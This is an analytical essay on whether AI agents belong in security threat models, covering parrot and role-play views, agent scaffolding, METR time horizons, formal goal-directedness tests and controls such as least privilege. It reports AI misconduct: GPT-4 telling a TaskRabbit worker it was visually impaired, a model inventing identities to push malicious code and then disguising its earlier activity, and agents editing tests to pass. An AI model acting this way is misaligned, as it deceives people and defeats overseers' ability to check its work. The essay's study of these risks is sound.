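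Bender has mostly defended the comparison. The co-authors looked back at the paper at *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), an event held by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. The organisers said that many of the harms it warned about had since occurred. Bender's lecture slides (2025) still included the octopus story. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies, and she classes language models among machines that generate synthetic media. In a public exchange reproduced in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, she linked hostility towards the metaphor partly to misogyny. She also asked the essayist Eryk Salvaggio, who had written that AI technology was advancing, how he was measuring that.

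Margaret Mitchell also returned to the subject in 2026 and denied in the title of her piece that AI is a stochastic parrot, though Salvaggio warns that the headline doesn't capture her whole argument. He sympathises with the original paper and has reread its central passage sentence by sentence. Salvaggio (2026) thinks one of its statements is easy to rebut, that the training data never included people sharing thoughts with a listener. Much of the internet consists of people doing that. He defends the statement on the grounds that the data preserve people's wording but lose their intent. He finds it harder to defend the claim that a model's text reflects no picture of the reader's state of mind, because companies now use human ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader.

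In *On Flocks*, he also insists that the paper was never a criticism of what language models could do. His extension of the metaphor, a "stochastic flock" of models that feed text to one another, likewise allows for systems that do complicated work. This reading makes the comparison easier to defend but less useful as an objection to a threat model, because if a parrot can write and run working code, calling a system a parrot gives a security team very little information about what it might do.

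### From "no understanding" to "no goals"

The octopus paper and the parrots paper deny that language models have communicative intents, which are one kind of goal. Neither argues that the models have no goals at all. Melanie Mitchell goes further, writing in The Yale Review that a language model has "no self-generated desires or motivations". In popular debate, people often argue that a model doesn't know what its words mean, so it cannot want anything, and therefore cannot be a threat.

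A system can want something without understanding the words it uses to get it, as Bender and Koller's octopus illustrates. The octopus understands no English, yet it wants company, cuts a cable to get it and deceives A about who is writing. Bender and Koller gave it these motives to make the story work, so the story is no evidence that language models have any. But readers follow the story easily, and they would not if wanting something required understanding the words used to get it. Dennett's chess computer is another example of wanting without such understanding, since it understands no language at all.

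A weaker version of the inference has some merit, because a system that cannot connect words with things will often fail when its plan depends on those things, as the octopus failed with the bear. But developers can reduce this limit on capability by giving the model feedback. If an agent runs a command and receives an error message, its next action depends on the state of the computer as well as on old text. Salvaggio considers a similar case, a chatbot that can look up whether a train has left the station. He replies that the timetable reaches the model as more text, so little changes at the level of meaning. He may be right about meaning, but a passenger deciding whether to run for the platform cares mainly about whether the answer matches what the train has done. Likewise, an analyst who wants to know whether an agent will respond to a blocked login cares mainly about whether the agent's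 actions depend on what happens on the computer.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) catalogue twenty-one concerns about treating AI systems as human-like, but they still accept talk of goals in a practical sense. They separate "as-if" descriptions that mention goals from claims about intention or understanding, which they think need further evidence. They call a system an "agentic tool" if it can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives and limits remain grounded in human design. On their account, a tool can pursue goals, which the category-error objection rules out.

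A stronger argument that models want nothing is based on biology rather than language. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, makes it in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*. He argues that only a system that must keep itself going can really care about anything. A cell dies if it fails to build and repair its own membrane, so things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, because no choice of words will make it fall apart. The essay applies the same argument to agents that carry out plans on computers.

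Di Paolo's argument is a good reason to doubt that any current model values its survival for its own sake. It applies much less to aims that people assign to a model, since a coding agent can keep trying different ways to fix a bug without caring about it.

### Playing a character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, and his co-authors Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed treating a chatbot as something that plays a character. The character may have beliefs, ambitions and fears that help an observer predict its next line, but these belong to the character, not to the model that produces it. They hoped that people could then use everyday psychology to predict and control these systems without forgetting how much the systems differ from humans.

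They compared the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because it doesn't commit to one part in advance as an actor in a scripted play does. At any point in a conversation, many characters fit what has come before, some more likely than others, and each new line narrows the range. They called this a superposition of characters. Two conversations with the same opening can therefore become quite different stories, depending on the words that follow.

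The role-play view complicates threat modeling. An analyst can predict what a given character would do, but must first know which character the model will play, and that may depend on small details of the situation. The view fits the later finding by Sehwag's team that a harmful tool's name affects how often an agent chooses it. It also suggests a limit on what one test can establish, because a model that behaves well as a helpful assistant in the laboratory may behave differently when a long and messy task puts it in a different role.

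Role-play by an AI agent can be dangerous in ways that acting on stage is not. A stage murder is harmless because the dagger is fake and because the actor has a life outside the part that gives him reasons to stop. An agent with working passwords can do real damage, and on the role-play view there may be nobody behind the character who has reasons to stop. Shanahan himself warned against taking comfort from this view. He thought that an agent playing a character bent on survival could do as much harm as a person in real danger, and that a fraud victim would get little consolation from hearing that the fraudster was only a role. He was concerned about models with access to tools, such as email or a bank account, because tools let a model act on what its character says.

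### The captcha test

The best-known story of a language model deceiving a person comes from safety tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. During the tests, a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs, was asked to solve a captcha, a puzzle of warped letters and numbers that websites use to keep out automated programs. He asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and GPT-4 answered that it was not and that it had a vision impairment.

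The testers, from the Alignment Research Center, had arranged most of what led up to this. According to Quanta Magazine, which drew on the center's transcripts, they instructed GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a captcha-solving service, and share the login details. They told it that it already had a TaskRabbit account, gave it a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown, and dealt with TaskRabbit on its behalf. When the model lost track of the task halfway through, they nudged it by supplying the reasoning that it could not solve captchas but the worker it had hired could.

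The excuse about bad eyesight came from the model. According to the system card, a safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4, the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the story to a much larger audience. He told it on the American talk show *Morning Joe* in autumn 2024, and again on *The Daily Show* and in *The New York Times*. In his version, GPT-4 failed a captcha test, found a human helper online and tricked him. Harari said this proved that AI could already manipulate people. One of the hosts called the example terrifying.

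An essay in Quanta Magazine calls Harari's version wildly misleading because the testers, not the model, chose TaskRabbit and supplied the false identity. His version is nearly the same as the one in OpenAI's system card, which leaves out the prompts and the human help. The essay suggests that a frightening story is good advertising for a company that wants its product to seem powerful, but it offers no direct evidence that this was OpenAI's motive. In April 2026, the magazine corrected its description of how the testers had guided the model.

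The essay deals convincingly with the supposed plan but less well with the lie. It describes chatbots as improvisers that produce statistically likely words, and it notes that poor eyesight is a likely reason for a woman called Mary Brown to need help with captchas. That explains why this excuse came up rather than a stranger one. But Mary Brown could also have blamed a broken screen or a lack of time, and any of these answers would have kept the worker on the job. Someone who knew only the assigned task and the false name could have predicted a reassuring falsehood, which is more specific than a general remark about likely words. However, this was a single conversation in which people stepped in to help, so it is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would have lied without them.

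GPT-4 was a poor candidate for the threat actor in this test because people chose the goal, the website and the false name, and operated the site. Developers have since built agents that can operate websites themselves, but whoever assigns the task still makes those choices. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that fears of a machine survival instinct rest on a mistaken idea of intelligence, but she still thought that systems with access to a person's bank account could have catastrophic effects, "even if they're just role-playing".

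## How models became agents, and tests for whether they pursue goals, 2018 to 2026

In the 2023 captcha test, GPT-4 needed people to operate the website for it. Developers have since made most of that help unnecessary, partly by adding software around the models and partly by training them on the results of their own actions. These changes weaken some premises of the category-error objection but not others.

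### What scaffolding adds

On its own, a language model receives text, returns text and stops. Software called scaffolding turns those replies into a series of actions. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its weekly sales report keeps arriving late. The software sends this task to the model, which replies with a request to list the jobs scheduled for Sunday night. The software carries out the request, adds the result to a running record and sends the whole record back to the model, which then requests the next action. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, or when the software reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

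The objection holds that people should analyse harm done with a tool by looking at whoever wields it. The loop makes that premise harder to defend, because the company may have written one sentence while the model chose sixty actions. Unlike a carpenter, who decides on every blow of the hammer, the company decided only on the result it wanted, so an analyst who knows its aims and skill still knows little about the agent's fortieth action.

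In scaffolding, a "tool" is a program that the model can call, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, whereas critics use the word for the whole AI system. The model writes a call in an agreed format and the software runs it. Without such programs, nothing changes outside the conversation until somebody reads the model's words and acts on them. Karnofsky's proposal for safe AI depended on that reader. Once the model can send the email itself, a mistake can do damage before anyone can refuse it, which further weakens the premise about wielders.

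Memory weakens another premise, that AI systems have no goals. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and between calls it keeps nothing except what the software sends back, so scaffolding saves notes to a file. After a restart, the agent can read that the reporting job failed because a password had expired, and that it has already tried the backup account. An observer who knows the outcome recorded in those notes can predict what the agent will work towards next, even without being able to predict its commands. A critic may answer that a line in a file is not itself a goal, which is true, but a threat model has to cover the file together with the model that acts on it.

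An agent with a large task can divide it into subtasks and hand them to other copies of the model, each running its own loop. This weakens the critics' reply that an agent's goals come from the person who assigned the task. Suppose a company asks about a late report, and one copy of the model instructs another to get access to the finance server. That instruction came from a model's estimate of what the task required, and the company's goals don't explain it.

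Permissions determine which files, accounts and machines the agent can reach. The critics' argument is strong here, because somebody at the company issued the agent's password and decided whether it allowed deletion as well as reading. Scaffolding therefore shifts the choice of means from people to the model, but people still limit that choice.

### What training by reward adds

Early models made poor agents even with scaffolding, because they lost track of long tasks, as GPT-4 did halfway through the captcha test. Developers improved them with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Developers give the model a task and a program that checks the result, such as tests that a piece of code must pass, whereas in next-word training the right answer is already in the data. The model makes many attempts, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring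 attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so.

Written as a formula, the aim is to find the parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

where τ is a whole attempt, R(τ) is its score, and E is the average over the attempts that a model with those parameters would make. Nothing in the formula refers to how a person would have done the job. If attempts succeed more often when the model tries a second method after an error message, training makes second methods more common, though no programmer wrote a rule about them.

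Reward training challenges the premise that AI systems have no goals more than any part of scaffolding does, because unlike next-word training, it rewards an outcome, namely passing a check. Still, a model could pass many checks through a collection of narrow habits, such as rereading error messages, without any general tendency to pursue outcomes. A check can also fail to capture what its writers meant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "specification gaming", in which a system follows its instructions literally while defeating their purpose. A coding model might, for example, make a failing test pass by editing the test, a method its developers did not choose even though they chose the reward.

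Reward training works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, credits this training with much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but notes that it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up, mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, that seems to coincide with the reasoning models of 2024. An agent may therefore not persist as well in a negotiation as in debugging. Breaking into a computer is closer to debugging, because a login either works or fails.

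### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises progress in a figure called the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, which can differ greatly from the time the agent takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task. For each agent they then fit a logistic curve, which predicts the probability of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

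P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

On METR's software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, reported these estimates in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and warned against taking the second one literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the tests included few very long tasks. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that take people far longer and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially,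 according to Newsroom America. In METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them thirty. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold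 increase.

Ordinary work seems to be harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google, at a success rate of 80%. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's update suggests the same for tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

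A long time horizon matters to the objection because of what it might imply about how an agent behaves. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, complain that benchmarks of this kind confuse intelligence with agency, and a simple calculation supports them. If a task has fifty steps and any slip ruins it, a model needs to get each step right 98.6% of the time to finish half its attempts. A model that often slips but recovers could reach the same horizon. Only the recovering model gives a security analyst reason to expect it to work around a safeguard, yet both models have the same score. The time horizon also measures only capability, not the propensity to do harm.

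### The functional reply

The functional reply to the objection is that if a system chooses methods nobody specified, and changes them when something blocks it, a threat model must represent that behaviour, whatever the system's inner nature.

Analysts use threat models to decide which safeguards are worth having. Closing a route to harm ends the danger if the program has no other, but removes only a fifth of it if the program finds another route 80% of the time. An analyst who ignores this second possibility will overrate the safeguard by the same amount whether the system has beliefs, imitates someone who has them, or does neither. The reply to the category-error objection therefore needs no assumption about minds, and it does not assign blame to anyone.

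In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Willem Fourie of Stellenbosch University describes a case that fits both conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the computer-security skills of Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several false identities and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. People had given the model its goal, so critics can trace the goal to them, but a threat model that listed only the goal would have missed the false identities. Fourie treats the case as anecdotal, and it cannot show how often such behaviour occurs.

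A critic might object that the functional reply covers too much, since flood water also goes round a barrier and nobody calls a river a threat actor. The comparison is fair, and a flood planner's model has to represent where the water will go next. So the reply cannot show by itself that an AI system belongs in the entry for the threat actor. That depends on which description best predicts the next route. Slope and volume predict the water's route well, but the most useful fact for predicting Mythos 5's route is that its task required someone to approve the code. Critics could also accept the whole reply and record the behaviour elsewhere in the threat model, as a property of the software, which makes little difference as long as they test for it.

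Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) made a similar case in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, before most people had used an AI agent. They declined to define agency as something a system has or lacks. Instead they named four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
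- Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

In their example, a person writing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. A factory robot may run for months without an operator and still have little agency, because it performs only the movements its makers intended.

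Chan and his co-authors used the word "agency" deliberately, to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They also responded to the worry that the word distracts from human responsibility, arguing that attributing agency to a system does not make people less morally responsible. They agreed with critics that talk of AI agency often hides human labour and decisions, but concluded that people who think AI agency is impossible will fail to notice when they are handing over their own decisions.

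This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that agency and human responsibility exclude each other. It is a weaker answer to Bryson, who feared how such language would affect the public, because a careful definition does not control how other people use a word. Even specialists can conflate what caused a harm with who should answer for it. Grey and Segerie, for example, sort risks by "who or what bears primary responsibility", and list AI systems that behave unexpectedly alongside people who misuse AI.

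Fourie's typology, published in August 2026, is meant to clear up some of this confusion. It classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its locus (human or non-human), which gives eight types. Fourie calls three of them conventional: the adult as a moral agent, the adult as a legal agent, and the corporation as a legal agent. Three are contested, including the idea that a whole people can bear moral guilt. The last two, the individual non-human as a legal agent and as a moral agent, are controversial, and an AI system would fall under these. Fourie thinks no AI system is likely to meet the standard for moral agency but wants to keep legal agency open as a possibility, since the law already lets corporations act without requiring them to have minds.

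None of the eight types is a functional actor. The typology classifies who can bear duties or guilt, and an analyst can predict that a blocked system will try another route without assigning it to any of the types. The prediction also doesn't depend on whether the system meets the strictest view of agency that Fourie reports, which reserves agency for living things. On that view, an agent must set its own boundaries, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to language models and concluded that the models are not agents. If they are right, "agent" is a misnomer for the software that companies now sell under that name, but the software will still try a second password when the first one fails.

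### Comparing "agent" with "device"

Whether a system pursues goals in the weaker, predictive sense is a question that researchers have tried to answer with mathematics since 2018. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, started from Dennett's idea that people describe some systems by their mechanism and others by their goals. They turned it into a contest between two hypotheses. A device maps inputs to outputs by fixed rules. An agent chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. An observer who starts with no preference between the two can use Bayes' rule, which gives

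P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Here G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents considered, and D is the same average over the devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each possible device reacted only to the square in front of it and to its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to one. The odds also favoured the agent hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was so hard that fixed reactions would rarely have found it.

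On one path, the triangle kept turning away from walls. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" fit this path so well that the device hypothesis was easily the better explanation, though an observer might have thought the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

The same calculation works for a security test. In an invented example, testers give a system a task in ten separate trials and block the obvious route each time. The system finds another route in eight trials and gives up in two. Suppose the agent hypothesis gives each detour a probability of 0.9. The device hypothesis describes a program with a fixed routine that only occasionally stumbles on another way through, so it gives each detour a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of the results are then:

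- Agent: 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0043
- Device: 0.2⁸ × 0.8² ≈ 0.0000016

The evidence favours "agent" by about 2,600 to 1. Someone who had thought the agent hypothesis a thousand times less likely than the device hypothesis should now think it about 2.6 times as likely. But someone who holds the strict version of the category-error objection gives the agent hypothesis zero probability, and no number of trials can change that. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so ten near-copies of one test would count for much less.

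However, the figure is as high as 2,600 only because the rival hypothesis predicts the results poorly. A language model has learned from a lot of text in which people persist. When a command fails, someone on a programmers' forum suggests another, and a detective who finds the door locked tries the window. A better device hypothesis is that after a block, the system outputs whatever usually follows a block in its training text. If this hypothesis also gives each detour a probability of 0.9, it predicts the ten results as well as the agent hypothesis, and the ratio is 1 to 1. An analyst who gives each of the two device hypotheses half the weight would find "agent" ahead by only about 2 to 1.

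The critics are right that eight detours in ten trials cannot show that the system pursues an outcome if imitation would have produced the same eight. But the imitation hypothesis they accept gives the next detour a probability of 0.9, and the functional reply depends only on that prediction. A security team that believes in imitation should therefore spend as little on a single barrier as a team that believes in goals.

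The method ranks only the hypotheses its users include, so improving the agent hypothesis can also change the result. On one path in the grid, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then changed course for another. Orseau and colleagues found that treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent with any single fixed goal, but far worse than treating it as an agent that could switch goals.

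### Changing what actions achieve

When an action stops being useful, a system pursuing a goal should stop taking it, while a system that only imitates may continue. Following this idea, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

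Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters then put the cheese mostly on the left and let the mouse learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start to choose left. By making such changes one at a time, the experimenters can work out which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

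In the invented security test, the testers could keep the obvious route blocked, make the detour useless, and tell the system that it is useless. The probability of a detour in each trial might now be 0.1 under the agent hypothesis, but still 0.9 under simple imitation. If the system takes the detour in only one of ten new trials, the evidence favours the agent hypothesis by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. If it takes the detour nine times, the evidence favours imitation by the same margin. A critic could then propose a more refined imitation hypothesis, in which the system also copies how people give up on useless detours. If that hypothesis is refined until it accounts for consequences in every test, it makes the same predictions as goal pursuit, and the two sides disagree only about what the system is.

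Kenton and colleagues concluded from their definition that a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, reward training counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its parameters no longer change. This helps the critics because it places much of a system's goal-directedness in the process that made it, which people run.

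The conclusion applies less clearly to a language model with scaffolding. Its parameters stay fixed while it works, so in one sense its policy never changes. But it can read that a server has moved and send the next command to the new address without retraining. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether the observer looks at the parameters or at what the model does during a single task, which is what a security team sees.

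### A score for goal-directedness

A yes-or-no definition is of limited use for comparing one system with another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In slightly simplified notation,

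MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and U is the supposed goal, written as a score for each outcome. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over the situations and choices that π produces. In each decision the system observes s and chooses d from n options. q is the observer's prediction. Each level of success at U, from very poor to perfect, has one q, the most random behaviour that reaches exactly that level. Making q as random as possible keeps the observer from adding assumptions beyond the goal. Taking the best q allows for systems that pursue a goal clumsily.

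In their example, another mouse sees cheese on the left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50 and a coin-toss prediction has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that walked at random would score zero. The system in the invented security test took the detour in 8 trials out of 10, so if each trial is a choice between trying another route and giving up, it also scores 0.19. It gets the same score whether it imitates persistence or pursues the outcome, because MEG measures only behaviour.

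The score cannot be above zero for a goal the system cannot affect. It is low for easy goals, because doing well at something easy is weak evidence of aiming at it. Less intuitively, a mouse that always avoided the cheese would score as high as one that always reached it, because its behaviour is just as far from chance.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little, because any fixed pattern of behaviour is perfectly directed at producing itself. For a threat model, it makes more sense to measure the things worth protecting, such as which accounts the agent ends up controlling. The calculation also requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems, and a score from one environment may not hold in another.

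A low score can also mean that a system lacks ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) therefore tested each model on small subtasks first, and used the results to work out how well it should do on the full task if it used all its abilities. Most models fell short of this on some tasks, especially when they had to gather information. An analyst who assumed that those models would use all their abilities in pursuit of a goal would have overestimated their performance.

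*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds technical faults in MacDermott's definition and argues that researchers looking for goals inside a model have trouble defining what would count as one. It is right that the results depend on the observer, since somebody chose which hypotheses or outcomes to include in every test described here. This dependence would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use a score to prove that a model has goals of its own, but it matters less in security work, where the assets to be protected determine which outcomes are relevant.

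### A language model in a maze

In February 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues applied several of these ideas to a language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published parameters, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to full maze. For each combination, they generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each, allowing at most one and a half times as many moves as the shortest path required.

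The agent performed worse on harder grids. It chose a best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest, and its score fell from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against the hypothesis that the agent is a simple device biased towards certain directions or layouts.

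The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The better probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, about 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many errors came from an imprecise internal map of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is suggestive at best. The real map still predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstructed one (about 87% versus 82.5%). A probe can also find information that the model holds but does not use, and when the researchers altered the internal activity directly, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once.

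The most telling experiments used grids containing a key. In one set, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, the kind of change Kenton's definition calls for. The agent mostly adapted, picking up the key in only 17% of runs, but when it made a wrong move on those grids, the move was towards the key 75% of the time. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, the agent picked it up 67.3% of the time.

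Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, both hypotheses from the invented example were partly right about this agent, since it usually left the key alone because it was pursuing the assigned goal, but was sometimes drawn to it because it was imitating what it had learned from games. The experiment used one fairly small model, a toy world and a goal written by people, so it gives no reason to think that the model had goals of its own. It does suggest that analysts could test whether agents with real access take an administrator's password left in a file when their task doesn't require it.

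## The "AI as normal technology" position, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, published *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They build their account of AI risk around precautions such as locking away a password that an agent doesn't need, as opposed to testing whether the agent would take it. Their version of the objection is more useful to a security analyst and easier to check than that of many critics, who say that AI is only a tool but don't explain how people should keep control of it.

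### Capability and power

The word "normal" misled some readers. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, though over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title for the original essay in an ideal world.

The central claim of *AI as Normal Technology* is that AI is a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". Narayanan and Kapoor mean this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They think people can keep control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

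Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. The usual fear is that growing capability will give AI systems enough power to put them beyond control. People with this fear tend to think that nobody can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they put their hopes in alignment, which means making a system act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they think people can decide how much power goes with it.

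Security analysts make a similar distinction when they list a threat actor's capabilities and opportunities separately. The agent at AWS, for example, needed power more than skill to do its damage. But the distinction weakens when an agent's capabilities help it gain power. If an agent can find flaws in software, its owner's limits on its power may last only until it finds one that gives it more permissions.

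Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI systems could talk people into giving up control. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, and they criticise tests in which subjects had little to lose by giving way, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity. They may be right, but deception works by changing what people think their interests are. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to win approval for malicious code, it was trying to get a maintainer to harm the project unknowingly.

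### Limits, audits and alarms

Narayanan and Kapoor treat two popular safeguards as extremes. Relying on alignment leaves safety decisions to the AI system, while requiring human approval for every action has a person second-guess all of them. They expect compulsory approval to fail in practice, because the person starts approving everything without looking, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. Branwen had used much the same argument to predict that agents would replace tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* the lesson is that people need forms of control that don't require them to approve every step:

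- **Auditing:** people assess how well a system meets its stated goals, before deployment and at intervals afterwards.
- **Monitoring:** people watch for departures from expected behaviour while the system runs, and step in when necessary.
- **Fail-safes and circuit breakers:** the system goes into a safe state when it malfunctions, or stops when it crosses a set threshold.
- **Least privilege:** the system can reach only what its task requires.
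- **Reversibility:** designers make it possible to undo what the system does.

Least privilege would probably have stopped the agent at AWS. Anyone who limits an agent's permissions is planning for the possibility that it will act wrongly, which is a good answer to a critic who thinks AI systems have no place in a threat model at all. But it doesn't show that AI systems should be listed as threat actors, because companies also apply least privilege to ordinary programs without assuming that those programs have intentions.

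Still, engineers cannot choose the right limits without predicting how the system will respond to them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend redundancy, a standard method in safety engineering. Suppose a company puts two checks between an agent and its customer database, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both checks fail together one time in ten thousand. But an agent that looks for a way past the first check may find a method that defeats both, such as using an employee's login. The pair could then fail almost as often as a single check, nearly a hundred times the rate the engineers expected. Engineers cannot determine which rate applies by classifying the agent as a tool.

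The claim that people "can remain in control" is also a prediction about how people will act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the pressure to control AI to come from the market, with regulation filling the gaps, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where by their account the cautious Waymo led the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that market forces worked much less well for social media, where it is hard to show that a company's product caused a particular harm.

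Agents could resemble either industry. A company whose production environment disappears will notice within minutes and can find out why. It may never learn that an agent copied some customer records or left a weak password behind, so it has less reason to pay for controls against that. The prediction is therefore more convincing for failures that companies readily notice than for those they may miss.

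*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a published reply, calls the belief that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". It objects that the original essay infers continuity with past technologies from the gradual arrival of AI's effects, and then infers from that continuity that AI is normal. The objection is sound with respect to control, because slow adoption gives people more time to build controls but doesn't show that the controls will work. The reply still accepts what the essay says about unreliable systems, misleading benchmarks and slow adoption, and says the essay's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

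### Misuse and misalignment

On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences belong downstream of the model, where attackers use it. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to gather personal details from social media, choose targets and write persuasive emails. These steps are harmful only in combination, and only the criminal's own software has a record of the combination. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training are better defences, because they work no matter who or what wrote the email.

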